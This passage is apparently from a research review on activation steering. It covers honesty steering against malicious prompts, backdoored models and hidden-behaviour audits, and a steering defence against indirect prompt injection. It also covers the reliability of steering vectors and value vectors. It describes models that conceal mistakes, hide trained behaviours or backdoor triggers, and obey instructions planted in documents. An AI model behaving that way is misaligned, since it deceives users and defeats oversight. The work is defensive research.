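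The honesty training data consisted of 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The compassion data consisted of 50 emotionally difficult messages, with system prompts that called for compassionate or dismissive replies. The model to be steered wrote all the answers.

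Herbster and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart by their average activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the steering direction u. This direction was nearly the same as the difference of means in the standard recipe, except for honesty on Qwen, where the cosine between the two was 0.80. The projection p = h · u measures how far an activation h lies along u, and the classifier labels the activation dishonest or dismissive if p is below the classifier's boundary, m.

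The first of the three methods is ordinary fixed steering, h′ = h + αv, where v is u multiplied by the gap between the average projections of honest and dishonest answers. Setting α = 1 therefore moves every activation by the distance from a typical dishonest answer to a typical honest one.

The second is steering to a target projection:

h′ = h + (s − p)u if p < m, and h′ = h otherwise

The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of good answers. Every activation on the wrong side of the boundary moves to the same point.

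The third is mirror steering:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)u if p < m, and h′ = h otherwise

At an alpha of 1, this reflects an activation to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

Suppose dishonest answers have an average projection of 1, honest ones have an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 3. Fixed steering with an alpha of 1 adds 4 to everything. A target alpha of 2 gives s = 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6. Three tokens would then move as follows:

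| Projection before steering | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly dishonest) | 0 + 4 = 4 | 6 | 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 2.5 (just below the boundary) | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 6 | 2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 4 (already honest) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 | 4 |

Fixed steering pushes the honest token far beyond the honest average, while the two adaptive methods, target steering and mirror steering, do not move it. Target steering moves the borderline token by 3.5, and mirror steering moves it by 1.

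Herbster and colleagues steered much harder than this. For honesty on Llama, they used an alpha of 4 for fixed and mirror steering and 36 for target steering. A target alpha of 36 sets the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, although these standard deviations are calculated from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror steering with an alpha of 4 moves a token from one unit below the boundary to seven units above it. These methods therefore make large changes to the tokens they select.

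### Results under malicious instructions

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty on 112 new scenarios and compassion on 40 new messages. A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, gave each answer two separate scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. The table gives the trait score, with coherence in brackets.

| | Llama: honesty | Llama: compassion | Qwen: honesty | Qwen: compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
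| Good prompt, no steering | 93 (95) | 81 (94) | 94 (95) | 83 (95) |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 (94) | 25 (88) | 31 (94) | 20 (91) |
| Malicious prompt, fixed | 75 (89) | 78 (87) | 80 (93) | 71 (95) |
| Malicious prompt, target | 77 (87) | 75 (91) | 66 (92) | 77 (95) |
| Malicious prompt, mirror | 62 (89) | 71 (95) | 54 (93) | 78 (95) |

Steering closed between 81% and 95% of the gap for compassion, but only between 37% and 78% for honesty. Mirror steering on Qwen scored 54, which falls in the judge's band for non-committal avoidance, so "restored" overstates that result. Fixed steering was the best method for honesty on Qwen by 14 points. These scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and strength in a search over many settings.

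Most of the gain in honesty depended on steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only Llama's generated tokens, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered the prompt too. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model answers. That is useful against a malicious prompt, but it is different from correcting a model whose bad behaviour has another source.

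They also tested longer conversations. In 20 of them, another copy of the model spent five turns questioning the steered copy about a failure the steered copy was hiding, in scenarios drawn partly from real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In another 40, the second copy played a distressed person over ten turns. All three methods kept the trait elevated throughout, but fixed steering made the model repeat itself. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. The model repeated itself least under mirror steering.

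The methods differed most in how much they damaged other abilities. Llama scored 82.2 on the MMLU exam without steering. With honesty steering, it scored 78.9 under the mirror method and 65.8 under the target method, while fixed steering lowered the score by about 13 points. With compassion steering, the mirror method barely lowered the score, the target method lowered it by about 4 points and fixed steering by about 7. The target method's large loss comes from borderline tokens like the one in the worked example. On Llama, ordinary exam text happens to project around or below the honesty boundary, so the method treats neutral tokens as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. On Qwen, the target method lowered the score by only about 0.6 points.

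The method that scored highest on honesty for Llama also lowered its exam performance the most, and the method that preserved exam performance left the model only partly honest.

Herbster and colleagues developed their methods on honesty and compassion, so they added toxicity as a fresh test. A malicious prompt telling Llama to insult people lowered its non-toxicity score to 20. Steering raised the score to between 79 and 85, close to the well-instructed model's 89. The target and mirror methods did this with little loss of quality on ordinary requests. With fixed steering at the strength needed, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The researchers measured that loss at a slightly later layer than the toxicity scores, so the two set-ups differ slightly.

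### The same honesty vector in four other settings

A broad remedy should also work on misbehaviour that looks nothing like the training scenarios. Herbster and colleagues applied the honesty vector from their 50 scenarios to four other problems.

The MASK benchmark pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. Llama answered honestly 53.6% of the time without steering, 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with fixed steering and 75.5% with the mirror method. Steering raised Qwen's rate from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found steering much weaker on this kind of test. Herbster and colleagues report that it cut dishonesty by 15% in that work, compared with 60% for their own best method, and they attribute the difference to better contrast pairs and a careful search for the right layer.

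Among Us is a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of a crew. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. They credit honesty for the rise, arguing that neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. But in their own exam results, Llama lost 16 points under target steering with the same vector, so some of the crew's 95% may come from impostors who played badly. The 80% is better evidence of honesty's effect, because the mirror method lowered the exam score by only about 3 points.

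In AuditBench, steering helps people discover what needs fixing in a model but doesn't fix it. The benchmark consists of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An AI agent tries to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases with the honesty vector as one of its tools, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

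In the last setting, emergent misalignment, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice and then steered it with the honesty vector they had taken from the original, aligned model.

| | Original model | After bad fine-tuning | With target steering | With mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
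| Average alignment score (0–100) | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

Honesty recovered to well above its original level. Herbster and colleagues conclude that bad fine-tuning leaves the honesty direction largely intact, so a developer could take a vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on later, untrusted versions. General alignment recovered much less. More than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned, and the average alignment score regained less than a third of what it had lost. One would expect this if honesty is only one part of good conduct, since a model can sincerely recommend a reckless investment.

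### Letting the activation set the strength

The target and mirror methods can't turn a trait up for one input and down for another, as the refusal example required. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* describes a method that can. It keeps the steering vector v but computes the strength from each activation:

h′ = h + (c · h + b)v

The weights c and the offset b are learned, while the model and the steering vector stay frozen. For example, suppose each activation had two numbers, c were (0.5, −1) and b were 0.3. An activation of (2, 0) would get a strength of 1 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3, and an activation of (1, 2) would get 0.5 − 2 + 0.3 = −1.2, so the same vector would push them in opposite directions. In one demonstration, the researchers used this to make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative.

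In tests on 11 tasks and four models, contextual steering learned its strength from only ten example answers per task. On Qwen2.5-7B, its average accuracy was 86.5%, against 65.1% for fixed steering along the same directions. On the three Llama models, the gain was 8 to 14 points. Almost none of the gain came from tone. Fixed steering did about as well at shifting sentiment (86% against 87.5%), slightly better at producing pompous prose, and equally well at making models refuse toxic requests. Contextual steering was far ahead on step-by-step arithmetic (76% against 42%) and translation (65% against 43%). This fits the idea that fixed vectors suit targets that need the same push everywhere.

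A rival method, which uses a classifier to decide how much of a preset strength to apply, did about as well as fixed steering, so adapting the strength was not enough by itself. The learned strength sometimes mattered more than the direction. On Qwen, contextual steering along a random direction reached 72%, beating fixed steering along a direction chosen for the task. On the Llama models, contextual steering along random directions did worse, but still about twice as well as fixed steering along random directions. Contextual steering is therefore partly a very small form of fine-tuning, and its success is weaker evidence that a model already contains a direction for the target.

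A much-publicized result from November 2026 turned out to be a case of the same method. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. Hsu and one coauthor had also worked on contextual steering.

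Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B had broad benefits because it targeted one fault that had been holding back many abilities, the model's tendency to get stuck repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit before the edit and 33% did afterward. Instruction following also rose from 21% to 62% on a standard test, because looping had been spoiling that too. But Astra couldn't meaningfully improve mathematics in Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops.

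### From one trait to good conduct in general

Emergent misalignment may be a similar case. Fine-tuning moves a well-behaved model away from its earlier state along a direction that researchers can find, and reversing the move can at best return the model to where it started. That falls short of general alignment. Before the bad fine-tuning, Llama gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions and had an average alignment score of 98.7, yet it was honest on only 56% of the MASK questions.

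So although one direction can make a model broadly bad, the opposite direction may not make an ordinary model broadly good. Herbster and colleagues improved results on MASK by steering with a vector for honesty, a trait they had named and written contrast pairs for. Their four extra settings are impressive evidence that a vector for one trait can work across very different situations, which is more than a sceptic would expect, but they don't show that one vector, or any set of vectors, can cover every value at once. Even for the misalignment that inspired the approach, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the question of whether models can robustly recover as largely unexplored.

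Researchers also have reason to be wary of calling any direction "alignment". In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt built these vectors deliberately, so his results don't show how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. But they show that a vector's success at one strength doesn't guarantee the same effect at another. He advises researchers to rely on thorough testing instead of on what a direction is supposed to represent.

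Experiments on security give some indication of how broadly a well-chosen vector works. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) used steering against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page and an AI agent that reads it obeys them. He subtracted a direction for following such instructions from every token of text that the agent's tools returned. Across five models, this cut the success rate of new attacks from 21–100% to 0–17%. The defence was less effective against a close variant, in which the agent carries out a legitimate action but the attacker chooses one of its details, such as the recipient of a message. The steered models resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich could read the compromised decision from the activations as the model wrote that detail, but the steering he tried at that stage didn't remove it.

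Backdoors are a harder test, because the user doesn't know what the bad behaviour is. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a general steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice tests didn't always reveal how much steering had harmed the models' written answers.

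A backdoor may be hard to steer away because it is designed to do nothing until its trigger appears, which also makes it hard to notice. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, affects answers to ordinary questions, so averages over those questions can capture the difference. Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger itself, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Honesty steering might help to find it, as it helped the investigator in AuditBench, if the model can describe its own trigger.

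## The view that steering is unreliable even on narrow targets

Some researchers doubt that narrowness makes a target suitable for steering. In several experiments, vectors for a single trait have pushed the model away from that trait on a third or more of inputs. On this view, whether steering works depends on how a model represents the particular trait, and a narrow target can fail as badly as a broad one.

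### Inputs that move the wrong way

The main evidence comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each input separately, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, each about one trait, such as an interest in science or a willingness to accept new goals. One question was whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". They built a vector for each trait with the standard method and tested it on new questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

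Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They recorded this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. For example, if the difference is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means a vector meant to strengthen the trait weakens it, and Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

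For every trait tested, the effect of steering varied widely from input to input. For several traits, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In some datasets, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, the inputs fell into two separate clusters.

An average can hide this. Suppose a vector at a strength of 1 has these effects on five questions:

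| Question | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The average change is +1.4, and the model now gives the wanted answer to three questions instead of two, but steering moved 40% of the questions the wrong way. On question 4, it turned a wanted answer into an unwanted one. Question 5 also counts as reversed, although its answer stayed the same, so the share of reversed inputs overstates how often a user would notice a failure.

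Part of the problem comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that "A" and "B" marked the trait equally often, as did "Yes" and "No", but steering still worked better when the answer showing the trait had a particular letter or word. The letter differed between traits, with "B" working better for accepting a neutral change of goal and "A" for one of the sets on self-awareness. The usual corrections for a model that favours one letter don't help, because they adjust how often the model picks that letter, not how far steering shifts its answer. Format explained a large part of the variation between inputs for some traits, but most of the variation remained unexplained for others.

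Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Vectors that worked well on the original prompts generally still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to carry over less well when the instruction had changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. Even a weak relationship like this one is a concern, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

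In 2024, researchers involved in this work combined these results with others in a wider critique, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, posted on the Alignment Forum. They argued that steering was unreliable and often damaged the quality of the text, and that researchers tested their methods in artificial settings and on their own datasets, where the methods looked good. They also recommended looking beyond linear methods. However, they took the correlation between original and changed prompts as good news for users, who could test a vector in a few contexts with little effort before relying on it. They thought steering might suit specific uses, such as refusal.

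### Why some traits steer better than others

Braun looked for the cause of this unreliability in the contrast pairs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. Two properties of the activations predicted which traits could be steered well.

One is directional agreement. Each contrast pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it, so the steering vector describes both pairs well. Now suppose the pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3). The average, (1, 0), points the same way as before, but the cosine is only 0.32. The individual differences are as long as in the first case, but the steering vector is a third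 as long because most of each difference cancels out. Braun found this pattern in real data, where the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable traits and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

The other is how well the steering direction separates examples with the trait from those without it, which Braun measured with the discriminability index:

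d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances describe where the two groups lie along the steering direction. If the means are 2 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ is 4. If both groups are also normally distributed, only about 2% of activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. An activation's position is then a weak indicator of whether the trait is present, and there is less reason to expect that steering along this direction will change the behaviour.

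Braun thinks a constant shift can't capture traits with low agreement and a low d′. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because what people call a single trait is several distinct behaviours inside the model. That would explain why a target's narrowness is a poor guide to how reliably it can be steered. All of Braun's targets were single named traits with contrast pairs written in advance, yet some were among the easiest things to steer, while steering others worked no better than chance.

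Braun acknowledges that these findings are correlations from one model. They also don't settle whether a better direction exists for the difficult traits. Braun found that other linear methods could fully separate the two groups even when the steering direction couldn't. This is weak evidence for a usable direction, because the methods were separating the same 1,000 activations they were fitted to. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate that many activations, even if they are labeled at random.

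### Which behaviours, and how much data

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours of five kinds. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, personality traits such as extraversion averaged 90.8 under steering, misaligned behaviours such as deception 71.3, stock characters such as pirates 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie only 51.4. When a prompt told the model whom to play, it scored about 89 on both stock characters and public figures, so it was capable of the roles. Results for formatting were mixed, since steering could produce double spacing but often failed with capital letters.

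Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, and it would divide targets by kind instead of breadth. However, when they searched over steering strengths, stock characters and formatting reached the highest peak scores, ahead of personality traits and misaligned behaviours. This order differs from the one in their main comparison, and they don't explain why. They also steered at a single layer, which may have suited some behaviours better than others.

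Bas and Novak found no relationship between the size of the gap between positive and negative examples and the success of steering (r = −0.045), which seems to contradict Braun. But they used the size of the gap alone, whereas d′ divides it by the spread within each group. They also scored how much of a trait the steered text showed, not how much steering had added, so a trait the model already displays could score highly even with a poor vector. Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its length, but it doesn't directly test d′.

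Bas and Novak suggest that about ten examples are enough to find a direction, while a hundred or more reduce the noise and allow stronger steering before the text breaks down. They illustrate this with one character, a vegan. Braun measured stability by comparing vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. For most traits, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector. Vectors for the least steerable traits generally needed more pairs to stabilize, but stable vectors didn't make those traits steerable. Braun still found the reversals when using 250 pairs for every vector.

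### Multiple choice and open-ended text

Tan and colleagues and Braun measured a single answer token, which makes scoring objective, but people mostly use language models to write longer text. The two formats can give different results even for the same request. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 towards corrigibility and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When given two options, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change," but without options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

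Pres and colleagues argue that a sound evaluation should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Probabilities matter because a single sampled answer can make steering look less effective than it is. In one example, they steered a model towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about getting a car now or a better one in a year. The model's completion favoured waiting, but the word "immediate" was as probable as the word it produced, at 0.39 each, so the answer alone would wrongly suggest that steering had failed.

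One evaluation of Llama 2 measured how steering changed the probability of whole replies to 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. The corrigibility vector did not make corrigible replies more likely. The vector for short-sightedness made both short-sighted and far-sighted replies less likely. Subtracting a hallucination vector worked better, mainly by making false replies less likely. However, GPT-4 wrote all the replies, so some may be text that Llama 2 would never produce.

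*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) repeated the comparison on four models, some newer and some older, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength for each behaviour on one set of multiple-choice questions, then tested them unchanged on another. The average gain in the probability of the wanted answer was almost identical, at 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The average effect of a well-tuned vector is therefore real and repeatable, so it is too broad to call steering unreliable in general. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, because the average can be repeatable even if steering consistently pushes some inputs in the wrong direction.

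Raj then applied the fixed settings to open-ended text, with 24 prompts per behaviour. A judge model, blind to whether steering had been used, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy both rose and fell as intended. Steering could make the models refuse less but not more, which weakens the suggestion that refusal is a natural use for steering. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. Raj also dropped 12 of the 288 comparisons because at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, so these scores leave out the worst breakdowns.

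Judges can make open-ended results look better than they are. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge can mistake text broken by strong steering for the target behaviour, for example by giving nonsense a high score for hallucination. A researcher who picks the strength with the highest trait score may then choose the setting that damaged the model most. To prevent this, Hundia and colleagues had the judge score fluency separately and rejected any setting where more than 3 of 32 answers failed the fluency check.

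Even with this filter, Hundia and colleagues got large effects in open-ended text, using vectors built from the models' own full-length answers instead of from answer letters. On Gemma 2 9B, at the best layer, steering raised the score for corrigibility from 0.59 to 0.97 out of 1 and the score for hallucination from 0.28 to 1.00. But on Qwen3.5-9B, the score for survival instinct, meaning a desire to avoid being shut down, rose only from 0.39 to 0.45. The contrast with Raj's results suggests that some failures in open-ended text come from building vectors out of multiple-choice answers. The results could also differ because Hundia and colleagues steered only towards each behaviour and tried strengths of up to 10, while Raj went no higher than 2 and limited how much accuracy the models could lose on standard tests.

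### How much the proposed remedies fix

Defenders of steering can reply that the failures come from poor settings. The best layer does vary between models. Raj found it about 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Hundia and colleagues showed that d′ can be used to find a good layer without testing every layer. In multiple-choice tests, choosing the best of the three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 97% of the gain from searching all 22 layers, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. In open-ended text, the figure was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector.

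That reduces the computation the search needs but doesn't improve its result. After the full search, the steered models gave the wanted answer to only 66% of the hallucination questions on Qwen3.5-9B and 80% on Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is less encouraging for reversed inputs. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the traits with the worst results, and the same layer remained the best for almost all of them. Greater strength can't help an input with a negative slope either, because it pushes the input further the wrong way.

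A developer could instead try to identify the inputs where steering fails. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an answer's position along the steering direction predicts if steering worked. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the prediction scored 0.92 to 1.00 for three behaviours in multiple-choice tests, but was near chance for sycophancy and survival instinct, which both had a low d′. In open-ended text, the prediction was inconsistent for all kinds of vector. Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering moved correctly in both directions in Raj's open-ended test, so a low d′ on multiple-choice questions doesn't rule out success in longer text.

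Better contrast pairs are another possible remedy. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, including explicit instructions to show the trait and five worked examples. Some of the resulting vectors pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same traits. No version was consistently best, and 29% to 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. Researchers can also discard inconsistent pairs before averaging, according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). The remaining pairs should then agree more closely in direction. But if the discarded pairs resemble questions that users will ask, the vector may still fail on them.

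The same paper describes methods that learn a steering vector by optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. These methods can give strong control, but they take more compute to train, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret. If the learned vector is fixed, it can reduce reversals only by finding a better direction. Contextual steering can also reverse the steering direction for individual inputs, but its reported gains are in average accuracy, which doesn't measure how many reversals it corrected.

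## Whether each value has a direction of its own

A steering vector that worked on every input would still control only one value. To align a model in general, a developer would have to steer many values. The simplest way is to build a vector for each value and add the vectors together. This works only if the values have distinct directions, so that raising one doesn't raise all the others, and if the combined vector has the same effects as the separate vectors.

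If both conditions hold, a developer can combine narrow targets into something more general, and the limit that Niranjan and colleagues proposed can mostly be overcome with more work. If all values share one direction, steering could still make a model better or worse overall, as the work on emergent misalignment suggests, but nobody could use it to rank honesty above loyalty. If the effect of adding vectors together is unpredictable, success with one value at a time is weak evidence about steering several together. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had trouble with more than two value vectors, but that alone doesn't show which condition failed.

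### What overlap costs

Suppose two values have steering vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c between them, and the model reads each value along its own vector. Adding a times the first vector and b times the second changes the first reading by a + bc and the second by ac + b. To raise the first by 1 and leave the second alone, a developer needs

a = 1 / (1 − c²) and b = −c / (1 − c²)

and the combined push has length 1 / √(1 − c²).

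| Cosine between the vectors | Amount of the first | Amount of the second | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.25 | −0.56 | 1.12 |
| 0.94 | 8.59 | −8.08 | 2.93 |

Moderate overlap is easy to correct. But at an overlap of 0.94, the developer has to subtract two large, nearly equal pushes, so a small error in either vector becomes eight or nine times larger in the result. The combined push is also almost three times as long, and longer pushes make the model's output less coherent.

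### Twenty values on a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for values relate to each other as Schwartz's theory predicts. They collected 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of 20 values and one that doesn't. Of these, 25,517 came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used the supporting premise as the positive answer, and had a Gemma model write the negative one. The other 911 samples came from psychological questionnaires. The main experiments used 200 samples per value, 180 to build the vector and 20 to test it.

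The predicted cosine between the vectors for two values k steps apart on the circle is cos(18° × k). Caring for people close to oneself and concern for equality and justice are neighbours, so their vectors should have a cosine of 0.95. Dominance over other people is opposite caring, ten steps away, so their cosine should be −1.

Before comparing real vectors with these predictions, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which can greatly change how similar two vectors look. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The real value vectors probably did have a large part in common, because the negative answers mostly dispute a proposal, for instance on grounds of cost or side effects, while the positive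 ones support it.

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines across all 190 pairs of values. They compared vectors made from activation differences with vectors optimised by gradient descent to make the model choose the right answer. The table shows two vectors of each kind and how much each raised the share of questions on which the model chose the answer expressing the target value.

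| How the vector is made | Match with circle: Qwen3.5-9B base | Match: Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Match: Llama 3.1 8B base | Gain in points: Qwen base | Gain in points: Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Difference in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Optimised on right and wrong answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
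| Optimised on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The best match in a base model is 0.51, well above the 0.22 that Abootorabi and colleagues got from Qwen's unsteered activations, so taking differences reveals a structure that is otherwise faint. The fit is still loose, with the circle accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking (0.51 squared is 0.26). A perfect score is not expected, since people's questionnaire answers also reproduce Schwartz's circle only approximately.

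The fall to 0.33 after instruction tuning is more of a problem for practical steering, because people use instruction-tuned models. Larger models did better within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. On Qwen3.5, the match for the difference of means rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. But Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.38, below a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻¹³ that their best result arose by chance. The calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recalculating the match would be a fairer test. The result did hold up in other checks. The difference of means on Qwen scored 0.44 with a fresh set of examples and 0.46 with every question and answer paraphrased. In *Dual Mechanisms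 of Value Expression* (2025), vectors for the ten original Schwartz values, built from English text, lost only a moderate amount of their effect in other languages, which is related evidence that such vectors capture more than wording.

Shared labels are a more serious worry. An argument about helping poor families might be labelled with both caring and equality, and two vectors built partly from the same arguments will be similar however the model represents values. When Abootorabi and colleagues preferred arguments with a single label, the match on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of means and from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features. Only about half of the examples in that test had a single label. The unsteered activations also matched less well, so the change of examples may explain part of the drop. The circle probably comes partly from the model and partly from how people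 labelled the arguments.

On Qwen, the optimised vectors steered nearly as well as the others but had almost none of the predicted structure. An optimised vector only has to make the model choose the right answer, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can do that. So a vector can control a value without being related to the vectors for other values in the predicted way. But on Llama, the optimised vectors steered far less well than the two difference-based ones in the table, so the description of the two kinds as comparable in performance holds only for Qwen.

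### Why a perfect circle would leave only two dials

A closer match with Schwartz's theory would make vectors more predictable, but it would not give a developer 20 separate controls. If every pair of values had exactly the predicted cosine, all 20 vectors would lie in one plane. The reason is the identity

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the positions of two values on the circle. It means that two perpendicular directions are enough to build every vector, so the developer has two dials.

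Suppose the developer wants a model to care more about achievement but no more about the neighbouring value, dominance. Within the plane, a push that leaves dominance unchanged must be at right angles to it. The push that also raises achievement points at freedom of thought, which is four steps from achievement and has a cosine of 0.31 with it. Raising achievement by 1 therefore takes a push of 3.2 towards freedom of thought, which raises freedom of thought by 3.2 and lowers tradition, on the opposite side, by the same amount.

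Real vectors match Schwartz's circle of values only loosely, so each may have a part that belongs to one value alone. Schwartz's theory can't predict what those parts will do. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treated the overlap between vectors as an advantage. They could add only two vectors, so they relied on each one to move the model towards compatible values as well. That works if the user's values follow the usual pattern, but less well for someone who, for example, is both very traditional and very keen on novelty.

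### What steering one value did to the others

Abootorabi and colleagues also measured these side effects in behaviour. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of different values, they steered a model towards one value and recorded how much more often it chose answers expressing the other. They then subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each tested value, and scored whether the remaining effect shrank as the two values got further apart on the circle. A score of 1 means that the remaining effects at the ten distances ranked exactly as the theory predicts, and −1 means that they ranked in the reverse order.

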